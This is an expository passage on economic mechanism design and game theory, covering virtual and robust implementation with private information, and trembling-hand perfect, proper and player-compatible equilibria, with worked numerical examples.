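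Money also makes more rules monotonic, because a test outcome can include a payment. In the voting example, voter 3's ranking changed from b, c, a to c, b, a while a was the winner. With utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for first, second and third place, the planner can offer voter 3 c for a payment of 0.8. This offer is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 before the change and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 after it, while a is worth 0 throughout, so voter 3 prefers the offer to a only after the change.

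A payment of 0.8 is large compared with what is at stake. Chen and colleagues also show how to keep all payments below any chosen limit when there are at least three players, but this requires monotonicity to hold with tests that involve only lotteries. No such test exists in the voting example when a wins for certain, so small fines don't make that rule implementable.

For functions that meet this stricter condition, Chen and colleagues again divide the decision into many reports. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the following values satisfy their conditions for a limit of 0.06.

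| What the planner chooses | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of reports of the state | 100 |
| Fine for misreporting another player's preferences in the first of these | 0.019 |
| Fine for being first to depart from one's own first report of the state | 0.018 |
| Fine for being the only dissenter in a later report | 0.0002 |
| Probability of the honesty lotteries when reports conflict | 0.0001 |

In the fuel example, each initial report needed a 4% chance of counting, because the loss from lying there had to exceed the fine of 0.02. Here the honesty lotteries can be much less likely, because a player's report about their own preferences doesn't affect that player's fines.

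Chen and colleagues extend their main result to rules that select several outcomes, again with three or more players. They also show that their mechanism still works if players have slight doubts about the state. The 1994 mechanism of Abreu and Matsushima doesn't have this property for rules that violate monotonicity. As Chen and colleagues explain, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely showed in 2003 that no mechanism based on deleting weakly dominated strategies can exactly implement such rules and also withstand these doubts.

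## Virtual implementation when preferences are private

The mechanisms so far rely on players knowing, or very nearly knowing, one another's preferences. Bidders in an auction and voters in a large electorate usually don't. Each player knows only their own *type*, which is all their private information: their preferences, their beliefs about the other players and sometimes facts that matter to the others. A state is now a list of types, one for each player. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, every type of every player chooses a best response to the other players' strategies, given that type's beliefs about those players.

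### Why a small lottery cannot buy honesty

A social choice function is *incentive compatible* if, when the planner asks players for their types and applies the function to their answers, no player expects to gain by lying while the others tell the truth. This requirement is easy to meet when three or more players all know the state, because the planner can ignore a lone dissenter. It is harder to meet when types are private, because nobody else can contradict a false report.

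Suppose a planner wants to give a painting, free of charge, to whichever of two people values it more, and to toss a coin if they value it equally. Each values it at £10 or £4 with equal probability. Someone who values it at £4 and reports this honestly gets the painting with probability 1/4. Claiming to value it at £10 raises that probability to 3/4 and expected utility from £1 to £3.

Accepting an approximation doesn't help much. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium in which each person's chance of getting the painting is always within ε of the intended chance. A low-value person who copies a high-value person gets the painting with probability at least 3/4 − ε, whereas the equilibrium strategy gives at most 1/4 + ε. Copying therefore gains at least £4 × (1/2 − 2ε), which is positive whenever ε is below 1/4, so no mechanism, however elaborate, can have an equilibrium that close to the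 intended chances.

The general proof, which Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust virtual implementation*, adapt to their own setting, has the same form. If a mechanism's outcomes are within ε of the desired ones, then

U(honesty) ≥ U(lie) − Cε,

where both utilities refer to the desired function and C depends only on how much is at stake. Virtual implementation requires this for every positive ε, so honesty must be at least as good as the lie. A small lottery can break a tie, but it can't reverse a preference whose strength stays fixed while the lottery shrinks. The planner could charge £5 to anyone who reports a high value and gets the painting, which would make honesty best for both types, but that is a different function from giving the painting away.

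### Types that no mechanism can tell apart

Incentive compatibility provides one good equilibrium, but the planner must still exclude the bad ones. In a companion paper to their 1992 mechanism, Abreu and Matsushima found that private information adds a second requirement, *measurability*. If no mechanism can induce two types of a player to behave differently, the social choice function must select the same outcome for both.

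The planner sorts each player's types into groups, in rounds. In round 1, the planner puts two types of a player in the same group if they have the same preferences over lotteries that don't depend on anybody else's type. In round 2, the lotteries may depend on which groups the other players belong to, and the planner splits any group whose members rank these lotteries differently. The procedure continues until no group splits. A function is measurable if it never distinguishes between types that are still in the same group.

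Suppose an energy authority chooses gas, oil or coal for Dora and her neighbour Emil. Dora's favourite is either gas or oil, with equal probability. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0.5 and coal is worth 0. Emil doesn't know which fuel she prefers. He is either a friend, whose payoff is 1 if Dora gets her favourite and 0 otherwise, or a rival, whose payoff is 1 if she gets her second choice and 0 otherwise.

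| | Gas | Oil | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, prefers gas | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dora, prefers oil | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Emil the friend, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Emil the rival, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Round 1 separates Dora's two types but not Emil's, because his have identical average utilities. In round 2, the authority can offer Emil a choice between the fuel Dora likes best and her second choice. His friend type takes the first and his rival type the second, so every type now has its own group and every function is measurable. If round 1 had separated no types, the procedure would have stopped, and only a *constant* function, which selects the same outcome in every state, would have been measurable.

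A mechanism can carry out these rounds with small probabilities. With probability 1%, the authority supplies whichever of gas and oil Dora names. With probability 0.1%, Emil decides whether she gets the fuel she named or the other one. The second probability must be smaller because if Dora expects Emil to be a rival, she could lie to trick him into choosing her favourite. She would gain at most 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 from this, but lose 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 in the first draw. With the remaining 98.9% probability, the planner can use the long form and small fines of the complete-information mechanism.

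Abreu and Matsushima showed that, with finite mechanisms and some further weak assumptions, a social choice function can be virtually implemented by deleting strictly dominated strategies if and only if it satisfies incentive compatibility and measurability. One of those assumptions excludes players whose preferences always coincide. Kunimoto and Serrano (2010) found that without it, the function must also ensure that players with identical preferences can't gain by lying together, not just individually. In a finite mechanism, the plan that gives such players the highest common payoff is always an equilibrium, so deletion can't remove it. If they do better by lying together than by telling the truth, that plan must produce an outcome the planner doesn't want.

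### Bayesian equilibrium and type diversity

Deletion arguments require measurability, but a planner who relies on Bayesian equilibrium can sometimes do without it. Duggan (1997), in *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, showed that incentive compatibility is necessary and almost sufficient for virtual implementation in Bayesian equilibrium, even with infinitely many types. Sufficiency also requires a condition called incentive consistency, which every function satisfies under standard assumptions. Duggan also gives an example of functions that a planner can implement exactly in Bayesian equilibrium but not even virtually by deletion.

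*Some Limitations of Virtual Bayesian Implementation* (Serrano and Vohra, 2001) shows that the standard assumptions matter. It describes an economy in which only constant functions are virtually implementable, although many others are incentive compatible. All of a player's types have the same preferences in this economy, so the planner cannot tell them apart. Under complete information, by contrast, almost every rule is virtually implementable.

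Virtual implementation can be possible even when measurability fails. Serrano and Vohra (2002), in *A Characterization of Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, give an example with three players and two alternatives, a and b. Each player is independently of type B with probability 0.8, say, and otherwise of type A. All three prefer a if most of them are of type A and b if most are of type B. Each player's payoff is 1 from the preferred alternative and 0 from the other.

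| | Expected utility of a | Expected utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Type B | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Both types prefer b on average, and with only two alternatives, both therefore rank every lottery by its probability of b. Round 1 does not separate the types, so only constant functions are measurable. Exact implementation of majority choice also fails, because if everyone always claims to be type B, the outcome is always b, and no player of either type would prefer a.

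The planner now follows the reported majority with probability 0.96 and does the opposite with probability 0.04. If everyone claims to be of type B, a player who really is of type B expects 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04, or about 0.923. Getting b for certain is worth 0.96 to this player, who therefore has a reason to object. When all reports are honest, the mixture is worth 0.96 to everybody, so nobody strictly gains by asking for b. A smaller probability of doing the opposite would also work. The lottery reveals the lie even though all the players want the same outcome in every state.

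Serrano and Vohra prove that every incentive compatible function is virtually implementable in this example, but their proof uses an integer game and covers only equilibria in which nobody randomises. They point out that measurability becomes necessary again if the planner has to use better-behaved mechanisms and exclude randomised equilibria as well. Their result is therefore open to the same objections as Maskin's mechanism.

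Their more useful finding is probably a simple condition on preferences, *type diversity*. Let U(t) be the list of type t's expected utilities from the basic alternatives. Type diversity holds if no player has two types t and t′ with

U(t) = βU(t′) + γ for some β > 0 and some γ,

which means that any two types of a player disagree about some fixed lotteries. If it holds, and no type is completely indifferent whatever it learns about the others, then every incentive compatible function is virtually implementable in Bayesian equilibrium.

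The voting example violates this condition, but the condition holds if we add a third alternative c that is always worth 0. Type A then prefers a for certain, worth 0.36, to an even chance of b or c, worth 0.32. Type B values the same two options at 0.04 and 0.48, so it prefers the even chance. With three or more alternatives, type diversity fails only by coincidence, and a slight change in utilities restores it. Serrano and Vohra conclude that incentive compatibility is the only important restriction in most environments.

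Type diversity is sufficient but not necessary. Emil's two types violate it, yet the authority could separate them in round 2. Type diversity can also fail in a way that doesn't look like a coincidence, when two types have the same preferences over outcomes and differ only in their beliefs about other people.

### Removing bad equilibria with large payments

Under the *revelation principle*, a planner can reproduce any equilibrium of any mechanism as the honest equilibrium of one that only asks players for their types. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that replacing mechanisms in this way is harmless in every environment only if the planner assumes that players will choose the planner's favourite equilibrium. The planner doesn't need this assumption if types are independent, no player's preferences depend on another player's information, utility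 is linear in money and payments can be as large as the planner likes. The planner can then get arbitrarily close to the payoff from any equilibrium of any mechanism by using one that asks for types and has honesty as its only equilibrium.

The method adds bets to a mechanism in which each participant does strictly best by being honest when the others are honest. Suppose two bidders each have a high or low value with equal probability. Bidder 1 pays bidder 2 a large sum if their reports match and receives the same sum if they differ. An honest bidder 2 reports "high" half the time, so bidder 1 breaks even on average with either report. If bidder 2 says "low" too often, bidder 1 profits by saying "high", and bidder 2 then wants to say "high" too. When the bets are large enough, every equilibrium has report frequencies close to those that honest bidders would produce, and honesty is strictly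 best against those frequencies.

These payments have to be large, unlike the small lotteries of virtual implementation, and the planner has to know the probabilities. If 60% of bidders had high values and bidder 2 reported honestly, bidder 1 could profit by always reporting "low".

### When the planner does not know the players' beliefs

Bergemann and Morris object to this reliance on known beliefs. In the usual models, the planner and the players all know the probability distribution of types. If types are correlated, players with different preferences typically hold different beliefs about the others, so a planner who learns a player's belief can infer that player's preference. Bergemann and Morris think this assumption is unnatural and makes measurability look so weak.

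In *robust virtual implementation*, the planner knows each player's possible *payoff types*, which describe information about preferences, but nothing about what players believe about one another. For each ε, there must be a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are all within ε of the desired ones, whatever the players believe. This is equivalent to requiring the same of all outcomes that remain after deleting only the strategies that are strictly dominated for every possible belief about the others' types. The choice between equilibrium and deletion, which mattered in the voting example, therefore makes no difference here.

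Two payoff types are *strategically distinguishable* if some finite mechanism leaves them with no message in common after this deletion. If they aren't, then in every finite mechanism there is a message that both might rationally send, given suitable beliefs. Bergemann and Morris find two necessary conditions for robust virtual implementation:

- *Ex post incentive compatibility*: honesty is a best response to honesty whatever the others' types turn out to be, and not just on average.
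- *Robust measurability*: the function treats strategically indistinguishable types alike.

The two conditions are also sufficient if the planner can always reward one player without making any other better off.

Their main example is the sale of a single object to I bidders. Bidder i has a payoff type θᵢ between 0 and 1, and values the object at

θᵢ + γ × (the sum of the other bidders' types).

The number γ measures how much one bidder's information matters to the others. It is zero when a bidder's value for the item is purely a matter of personal taste, and higher for something like an oil field, where a rival's survey helps show what the field is worth.

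Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2013), in a paper also called *Robust virtual implementation*, simplify the example to three bidders whose types are either 0 (low) or 1 (high). Suppose the winner is chosen at random from those who report the highest type, and pays nothing if at most one bidder reports "high", γ if two do and 2γ if all three do. When the others are honest, a low bidder who claims to be high can only break even, and a high bidder gains 1 by winning. Honesty is therefore a best response to honesty whatever the others' types are, but low bidders are indifferent between honesty and lying.

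If γ is 0.4, the planner can separate the types with a single offer. A low bidder expects the object to be worth between 0 and 0.8, and a high bidder expects it to be worth between 1 and 1.8, depending on the bidder's beliefs about the others. If the planner offers the object at 0.9 with a small probability, every high bidder strictly prefers to accept and every low bidder strictly prefers to refuse.

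If γ is 0.6, these ranges become 0 to 1.2 and 1 to 2.2, which overlap. The object is worth 1 both to a high bidder who is sure that both rivals are low and to a low bidder who thinks each rival is high with probability 5/6, so these two bidders make the same choice from any fixed set of offers. High and low rivals may be indistinguishable for the same reason. If they send the same message, the planner cannot separate the two bidders by making offers depend on the rivals' reports.

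With types anywhere between 0 and 1, the separation takes many rounds. Suppose the planner has already separated all types that are more than a distance w apart. A bidder who knows which group each rival belongs to can still be uncertain about the sum of the rivals' types by up to (I − 1)w, and this changes the bidder's value by up to γ(I − 1)w. Two types further apart than that can never have the same expected value, so the planner can separate them in the next round. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by γ(I − 1). With three bidders and γ = 0.4, it falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, and below 0.01 after 21 rounds. It shrinks to zero exactly when

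γ < 1/(I − 1).

At or above this threshold, all types are indistinguishable, and only constant functions are robustly virtually implementable. The threshold is 1/2 for three bidders and 1/10 for eleven. Selling to the bidder with the highest value can satisfy ex post incentive compatibility for any γ up to 1. With three bidders and γ between 1/2 and 1, the planner can therefore have a truthful equilibrium for every belief but can't rule out equilibria with the wrong outcomes. Also deleting weakly dominated strategies in a finite mechanism wouldn't help.

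Below the threshold, a simple mechanism is enough for the sale. The planner asks bidders for their types, then usually applies the efficient rule with suitable prices, but with a small probability allocates the object at random. In a wider class of similar settings, Bergemann and Morris find that robust measurability coincides with the corresponding condition for exact implementation, so allowing a small error gains the planner almost nothing.

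### A planner who knows a little about beliefs

Artemov and colleagues think this conclusion is too pessimistic. They let the planner rule out, perhaps from past experience, some beliefs that players might hold about one another's payoff types, while still assuming nothing about what players believe about one another's beliefs. Incentive compatibility and measurability, restricted to the remaining beliefs, are again necessary, and they are sufficient if small transfers of utility are possible. Measurability then almost always holds, because it can fail only if two payoff types have beliefs that make their preferences exactly the same.

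In the three-bidder example with γ = 0.6, a low and a high bidder value the object equally only if the low bidder's probability that a given rival is high exceeds the high bidder's by exactly 5/6. If the planner has a short list of possible beliefs, two of them would differ by that amount only by coincidence.

This is less reassuring if the planner can only narrow beliefs to a range. A range of probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 includes many pairs that differ by exactly 5/6, and removing a few beliefs doesn't get rid of them all. Bergemann and Morris make a related point about the version with types anywhere between 0 and 1. If every type in that version may hold the same set of beliefs, the type diversity condition that Artemov and colleagues use holds only when the set contains a single belief.

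But the planner may not need to know much about the bidders' beliefs. Bergemann and Morris also calculate the threshold for γ when every bidder's beliefs put a weight of at least 1 − δ on the uniform distribution. It rises from 1/(I − 1) to 1/(δ(I − 1)), so with three bidders and γ = 0.6, any δ below 5/6 is enough. In the two-type version, the planner then only has to exclude beliefs that put the chance that a rival is the high type at 1/12 or less, or at 11/12 or more.

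Incentive compatibility doesn't become easier to satisfy in the same way. Artemov and colleagues note that it remains as demanding as ex post incentive compatibility even when a negligible set of beliefs is excluded. In some settings, only constant functions satisfy ex post incentive compatibility.

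## Trembling-hand perfection: choosing among equally good strategies

Virtual implementation breaks ties by changing the mechanism. If nobody can change the mechanism, we can only break ties by assuming more about the players. Reinhard Selten assumed that any player may, with a small probability, use a strategy by mistake.

In the following game, Ann picks a row and Ben picks a column. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

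| | Ben: Left | Ben: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Top and Left form a Nash equilibrium, but so do Bottom and Right. If Ann is certain that Ben will choose Right, she gets 0 from either row and has no reason to leave Bottom. But if she thinks there is a 0.1% chance that Ben will choose Left by mistake, Top is worth 0.001 to her and Bottom is still worth 0, so she strictly prefers Top. Any positive probability of Left would have the same effect. Likewise, Ben strictly prefers Left if he thinks there is any chance that Ann will choose Top by mistake.

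### Selten's definition

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, made this idea precise. Suppose player i intends to use strategy sᵢ but actually plays

(1 − εᵢ)sᵢ + εᵢσᵢ,

where εᵢ is a small positive number and σᵢ gives every strategy of player i some probability. Players make their mistakes independently of one another. Each player then chooses a best response to what the others will actually do, mistakes included. A *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* is a limit of the equilibria of such games as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero.

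van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives an equivalent definition that is easier to check. A list of strategies s is perfect if there is a sequence s¹, s², s³, … that converges to s, where

- every strategy of every player has positive probability at each step, and
- each player's strategy in s is a best response to the other players' strategies at each step.

An equilibrium has to survive only one such sequence, not every kind of mistake, so the concept is weaker than it may first appear.

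Every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium. The theorem that proves Nash equilibria exist also proves that the game with mistakes has an equilibrium, for any fixed probabilities of mistakes. As the mistakes become rarer, some sequence of these equilibria must converge to a perfect equilibrium, because the players' probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

The definition rules out the equilibrium in which the three voters all prefer a but all vote for b. If each of the other two votes for a by mistake with probability ε, they split with probability 2ε(1 − ε), about 0.002 when ε is 0.001. A voter who switches to a raises the chance that a wins by exactly that much. The only perfect equilibrium is for all three to vote for a, so a planner who trusts voters to reason this way can keep majority voting as it is.

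### Why trembles affect only ties

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and one strategy gives a player g more than another when nobody makes a mistake. If somebody errs with probability ε, the second strategy can do better by at most 1 in those cases. The first strategy is therefore still better if

(1 − ε)g > ε.

When g is 0.01, this holds for any ε below about 0.0099. Since ε goes to zero in Selten's definition, any strict advantage, however small, eventually outweighs the mistakes. The mistakes can therefore affect the choice only between strategies that are equally good without them.

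Trembles therefore never eliminate a *strict* equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best response. In Glazer and Rosenthal's game, both players choosing blue is a strict equilibrium and so a perfect one, even though it gives each player only half the payoff of both choosing red.

Perfect equilibrium takes the probability of a mistake to zero, so the tremble isn't an estimate of how often people make mistakes. Suppose a safe strategy gives Ann 0.01 less than a risky one if Ben doesn't err, and 1 more if he does. If she thinks he errs 2% of the time, she should play safe, since on average she gives up 0.0098 and gains 0.02. Perfect equilibrium predicts that she'll take the risk, because the average gain from playing safe goes to zero with the probability of a mistake, while the average loss doesn't. Experiments are needed to find out how likely people actually think others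 are to make mistakes.

Trembles favour cautious strategies, which may lead to worse outcomes for everyone. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives this example.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Bottom and Right form a Nash equilibrium that gives each player 2. But if Ben means to choose Right and chooses each of the other columns by mistake with probability 0.001, Ann expects 1.997 from Middle and 1.996 from Bottom, so she prefers Middle. Ben prefers Centre for the same reason. The only perfect equilibrium is Middle and Centre, where each player gets 1 instead of 2 because both guard against an expected loss of 0.001.

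### Trembles and weak dominance

In all these examples, trembles eliminate a weakly dominated strategy, as they always do in games where players choose at the same time. Mistakes give every combination of the others' strategies a positive probability, including those against which the dominated strategy does worse, so that strategy can't be a best response.

Conversely, in a two-player game, any Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy is perfect. Because Ann's strategy isn't weakly dominated, it is a best response to some belief β that gives each of Ben's strategies a positive probability. It is also a best response to Ben's equilibrium strategy, so it is a best response to any mixture of β and that strategy. Ben's mistakes can therefore follow β. The same construction, with the roles reversed, gives suitable mistakes for Ann.

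The converse fails with three or more players, because a belief that justifies Ann's strategy may require the other players' mistakes to be correlated. Suppose Ben and Carol each have two strategies, one of which is strictly best whatever anyone else does. Ann's payoff depends only on her own strategy and on how many of them use the other strategy by mistake.

| | Neither errs | Exactly one errs | Both err |
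|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: Top | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann: Bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bottom isn't weakly dominated, since it does better than Top when Ben and Carol both err. It is also part of a Nash equilibrium, because the two rows are equally good when nobody errs. But if each errs independently with probability 0.001, exactly one errs with probability 0.001998 and both err with probability 0.000001. Top is then better, and remains better as the mistakes become rarer, so the equilibrium with Bottom isn't perfect.

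Ann could reasonably choose Bottom if she thought that Ben and Carol might both misread the same instructions. If they err together with probability 0.001, and each errs alone with probability 0.0001, Bottom is the better choice. Selten's definition excludes this belief because it requires mistakes to be independent.

The connection with weak dominance also changes in games where players move in turn, which were Selten's main concern. In such games, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Selten had earlier addressed this by requiring equilibrium play in every part of the game that is a game in its own right, but some difficulties remained. In the 1975 paper, a player may tremble separately at each decision, so players have to allow for their own later mistakes as well as other people's.

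van Damme gives an example in which Ann can either let Ben make the final decision or make it herself. If she lets him decide, the right choice gives her 1 and Ben 2. If she decides, the right choice gives each of them 1. A wrong choice gives both of them nothing. The plan "decide myself, and choose correctly" guarantees Ann 1, so it weakly dominates letting Ben decide. But if she expects to make a mistake with probability 0.002 and expects Ben to make one with probability 0.001, she gets 0.998 on average by deciding and 0.999 by leaving it to him. Letting Ben decide can therefore be part of a perfect equilibrium of the sequential game. In 1984 van Damme proposed *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, in which players allow for other people's mistakes but not their own.

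### Primary and secondary beliefs

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, restate perfect equilibrium without sequences of mistakes. They give each player a list of probability distributions p₁, p₂, …, p_K over what the others will do, where p₁ is the player's primary theory, p₂ is a secondary theory, and so on. The player compares strategies by their expected utility under p₁. If the strategies tie, the player compares them under p₂, and continues down the list until they differ. These beliefs are called *lexicographic* because a dictionary orders words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

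In the two-by-two game, Ann's primary theory might be that Ben will choose Right, and her secondary theory that he will choose Left. Top and Bottom both give her 0 under the primary theory, but under the secondary theory Top gives 1 and Bottom gives 0, so she chooses Top. If Bottom had given her even slightly more than Top against Right, she would have chosen Bottom without consulting the secondary theory.

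Beliefs have *full support* if everything the others could do has positive probability in at least one of the theories. Blume and colleagues require primary theories to match the players' actual strategies, and players to use only strategies that are best under their whole list of theories. With two players, the equilibria that meet these conditions for some full-support beliefs are exactly the perfect ones.

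The two approaches agree because a player can combine the theories into a single ordinary belief, (1 − r)p₁ + rp₂. If the player has finitely many strategies and r is small enough, this belief leads to the same strict preferences as the list. Blume and colleagues prove a converse: any sequence of beliefs about finitely many possibilities contains a subsequence of such mixtures, possibly of more than two theories, in which the weights on the later theories go to zero.

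Ordinary expected-utility theory allows players to choose weakly dominated strategies, as Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel explain in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty* (1991). In the restatement, perfect equilibrium adds full-support lexicographic beliefs, under which a player regards some cases as infinitely less likely than others but never ignores them completely. The secondary theory doesn't have to be about mistakes. Ann may suspect that Ben's payoffs differ from the ones she was told, or that he has reasoned his way to the other equilibrium.

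With three or more players, full support alone ensures only that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. In the three-player example, Ann could justify Bottom with the primary theory that neither Ben nor Carol errs, the secondary theory that both do, and a third theory that only one does. To get perfect equilibrium, Blume and colleagues also assume that the players' theories all come from one common list and that each player's choice is independent of the others' in a strong sense. This independence makes a double mistake infinitely less likely than a single one, but they concede that it is a stringent requirement and may not be completely compelling. *Perfect equilibrium and lexicographic beliefs* (2002) builds independence in from the start by giving separate theories about each player's strategies.

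### Ties that trembles leave alone

Trembles can't break a tie between two strategies that always give a player the same payoff. Suppose Ann can press a red or a green button and gets 1 either way, whatever Ben does, while Ben gets 1 only if she presses green. Ben's possible mistakes give Ann no reason to prefer either button, so pressing red is compatible with perfect equilibrium, even though it hurts Ben and doesn't help Ann. To exclude it, we would need to give Ann another motive, such as a slight preference for helping Ben.

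Equilibria in which players randomise also involve ties. In *matching pennies*, Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins 1 from Ann if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each chooses heads with probability 1/2. Ann is then indifferent between heads, tails and every way of randomising between them.

Mistakes don't break the tie, because the players can compensate for them. If Ben has a 0.1% chance of choosing heads by mistake, he can intend heads with probability 0.4995, so that he actually plays heads half the time and Ann's tie remains. Selten's definition requires only one suitable sequence of mistakes, so we can often choose mistakes that preserve a tie. Blume and colleagues give a game where a mistake towards an unused strategy would on its own destroy the only equilibrium. The equilibrium survives only if the player's secondary theory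 also includes a strategy that the primary theory already allows.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, uses the term *neutral equilibrium* for a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response but not the only one. Suppose Ann believes that Ben can work out her strategy. If she settles on heads, she expects him to choose tails, so she regrets her choice. She has no such regret if she settles on an even chance of heads and tails, but that strategy is only weakly self-ratifying, because once she has adopted it, choosing heads for certain looks just as good.

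Gibbard argues that this problem doesn't require a rational opponent. For example, a gene might make smoking cause cancer and also make its carriers more reckless about smoking. The higher the chance of smoking you give yourself, the more likely you are to have the gene. At some intermediate chance, smoking and not smoking look equally good. Nobody else is making a choice, so no other player's mistake could break the tie.

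Gibbard doesn't claim to have a complete solution, but suggests that rationality may allow more than one choice in a neutral equilibrium. Ann could choose heads or tails for certain, as long as Ben doesn't know which. The probability of 1/2 then describes Ben's uncertainty about Ann, so she doesn't have to toss a coin.

John Harsanyi had reached a similar interpretation in 1973 by slightly changing the payoffs, as van Damme recounts. Suppose Ann gets a small bonus for choosing heads, equally likely to be anything from −0.001 to 0.001, and only she knows how much it is. She chooses heads if the bonus is positive and tails if it is negative. She is almost never indifferent and never randomises, but Ben still thinks heads has a probability of 1/2. Ben can have a similar private bonus. The bonuses break the ties without changing what either player expects the other to do.

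### Which mistakes should players expect?

When trembles do break a tie, the result can depend on which mistakes are more likely. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, showed this by adding a bad strategy for each player to the two-by-two game. In the larger game, the original Bottom and Right are called Middle and Centre.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
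| Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| Bottom | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

In the smaller game, trembles eliminated the equilibrium in which both players got 0. In the larger game, Middle and Centre form a perfect equilibrium. Suppose Ben intends to choose Centre but chooses Left with probability 0.001 and Right with probability 0.001. Ann's expected payoffs are:

- Top: 0.001 × 1 + 0.998 × 0 + 0.001 × (−9) = −0.008
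- Middle: 0.001 × 0 + 0.998 × 0 + 0.001 × (−7) = −0.007
- Bottom: 0.001 × (−9) + 0.998 × (−7) + 0.001 × (−7) = −7.002

Middle is best for Ann. Because the game is symmetric, Centre is best for Ben when Ann makes similar mistakes. The same comparison holds for smaller mistakes as long as Left and Right remain equally likely.

The new strategies are so bad that nobody would choose them deliberately. If we change the payoffs in the bottom right cell from −7 to −8, the new strategies become strictly dominated, but the comparison between Top and Middle stays the same. Van Damme regards this as a defect of perfect equilibrium, because strictly dominated strategies shouldn't affect which equilibria count as reasonable.

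If Ben chooses Left with probability l and Right with probability r, Top gives Ann l − 9r and Middle gives her −7r. Top is better exactly when l is more than 2r. Middle therefore remains a best choice for Ann only if Ben is at least half as likely to make the disastrous mistake as the mild one. When Ann intends Middle, choosing Right lowers Ben's payoff by about 7, while choosing Left lowers it by only 0.001. It seems odd to expect him to make both mistakes equally often.

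Myerson's *proper equilibrium* requires costlier mistakes to be much rarer. In an ε-proper list of strategies, every strategy has positive probability. If strategy a gives player i a lower expected payoff than strategy b, their probabilities must satisfy

sᵢ(a) ≤ ε · sᵢ(b).

A proper equilibrium is a limit of such lists as ε goes to zero.

In the example, suppose ε is 0.01. If Ben chooses Left by mistake with probability 0.001, he can choose Right with probability at most 0.00001. At that maximum, Ann expects 0.00091 from Top and −0.00007 from Middle. Since Middle is worse than Top, its probability can be at most 1% of Top's, so Ann can't choose Middle nearly all the time. Middle and Centre are therefore not a proper equilibrium. Only Top and Left remain, as in the smaller game. Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that every proper equilibrium is perfect.

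Proper equilibrium gives the more sensible answer here, but its assumption about mistakes is extreme. Fudenberg and He (2021), in *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, point out that it makes the worse of two mistakes infinitely less likely, however small the difference in payoff. A mistake that lowers a player's payoff by 0.501 must become infinitely rarer than one that lowers it by 0.5. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that the usual story about proper equilibrium doesn't explain why severe mistakes should be so much rarer.

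Other equilibrium concepts make different assumptions about mistakes. Harsanyi and Selten proposed one in 1988 that treats all mistakes as equally likely, which would bring back Myerson's bad equilibrium. In van Damme's *approachable equilibrium*, players can make mistakes less likely by putting in effort. More harmful mistakes are then less likely, but not infinitely less likely under standard assumptions about how much effort this takes. We can reject Middle by assuming only that Ben is less than half as likely to choose Right as Left, which is much easier to believe than Myerson's general rule.

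### Trembles as experiments

Fudenberg and He interpret trembles as deliberate experiments by players who are still learning how others behave. In their model, people are born into different roles and play the same game many times against new opponents. A person may try a strategy that doesn't currently look best in order to learn something that could be useful later. Some people have more reason than others to try a particular strategy, which justifies treating some trembles as more likely.

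Fudenberg and He call Ann more *player-compatible* with strategy t than Ben is with strategy s if, given the behaviour of everyone except Ann and Ben, t would be strictly best for Ann whenever s would be at least as good as any other strategy for Ben. This must hold whenever the other players use all their strategies with positive probability, even if their choices are correlated. In *player-compatible equilibrium*, Ann must then be at least as likely to tremble to t as Ben is to tremble to s.

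One of their examples is a game about forming links between two groups. Each player chooses to be active or inactive, and active players link with every active player in the other group. Each link has a cost for the player and brings a benefit that depends on the partner. Suppose each group has one player whose links cost 2 each and another whose links cost 4 each. One of the two gives partners a benefit of 8, and the other gives a benefit of 1.

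If everyone is inactive, each player is indifferent between being active and inactive, because nobody can form a link alone. Whether this equilibrium survives depends on the trembles. Low-cost players are more compatible with being active, so they must tremble to it at least as often as high-cost players. Let l be the probability that a low-cost player trembles to being active, and h the probability for a high-cost player.

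| | Low-cost players give 8, high-cost players give 1 | Low-cost players give 1, high-cost players give 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost player's gain from being active | 6l − h | 6h − l |
| High-cost player's gain from being active | 4l − 3h | 4h − 3l |

In the first case, both gains are positive whenever l is at least h, so everyone prefers to be active and the inactive equilibrium disappears. In the second case, both gains are negative if l is more than six times h. The people who experiment most are then the least rewarding partners, and everyone may stay inactive.

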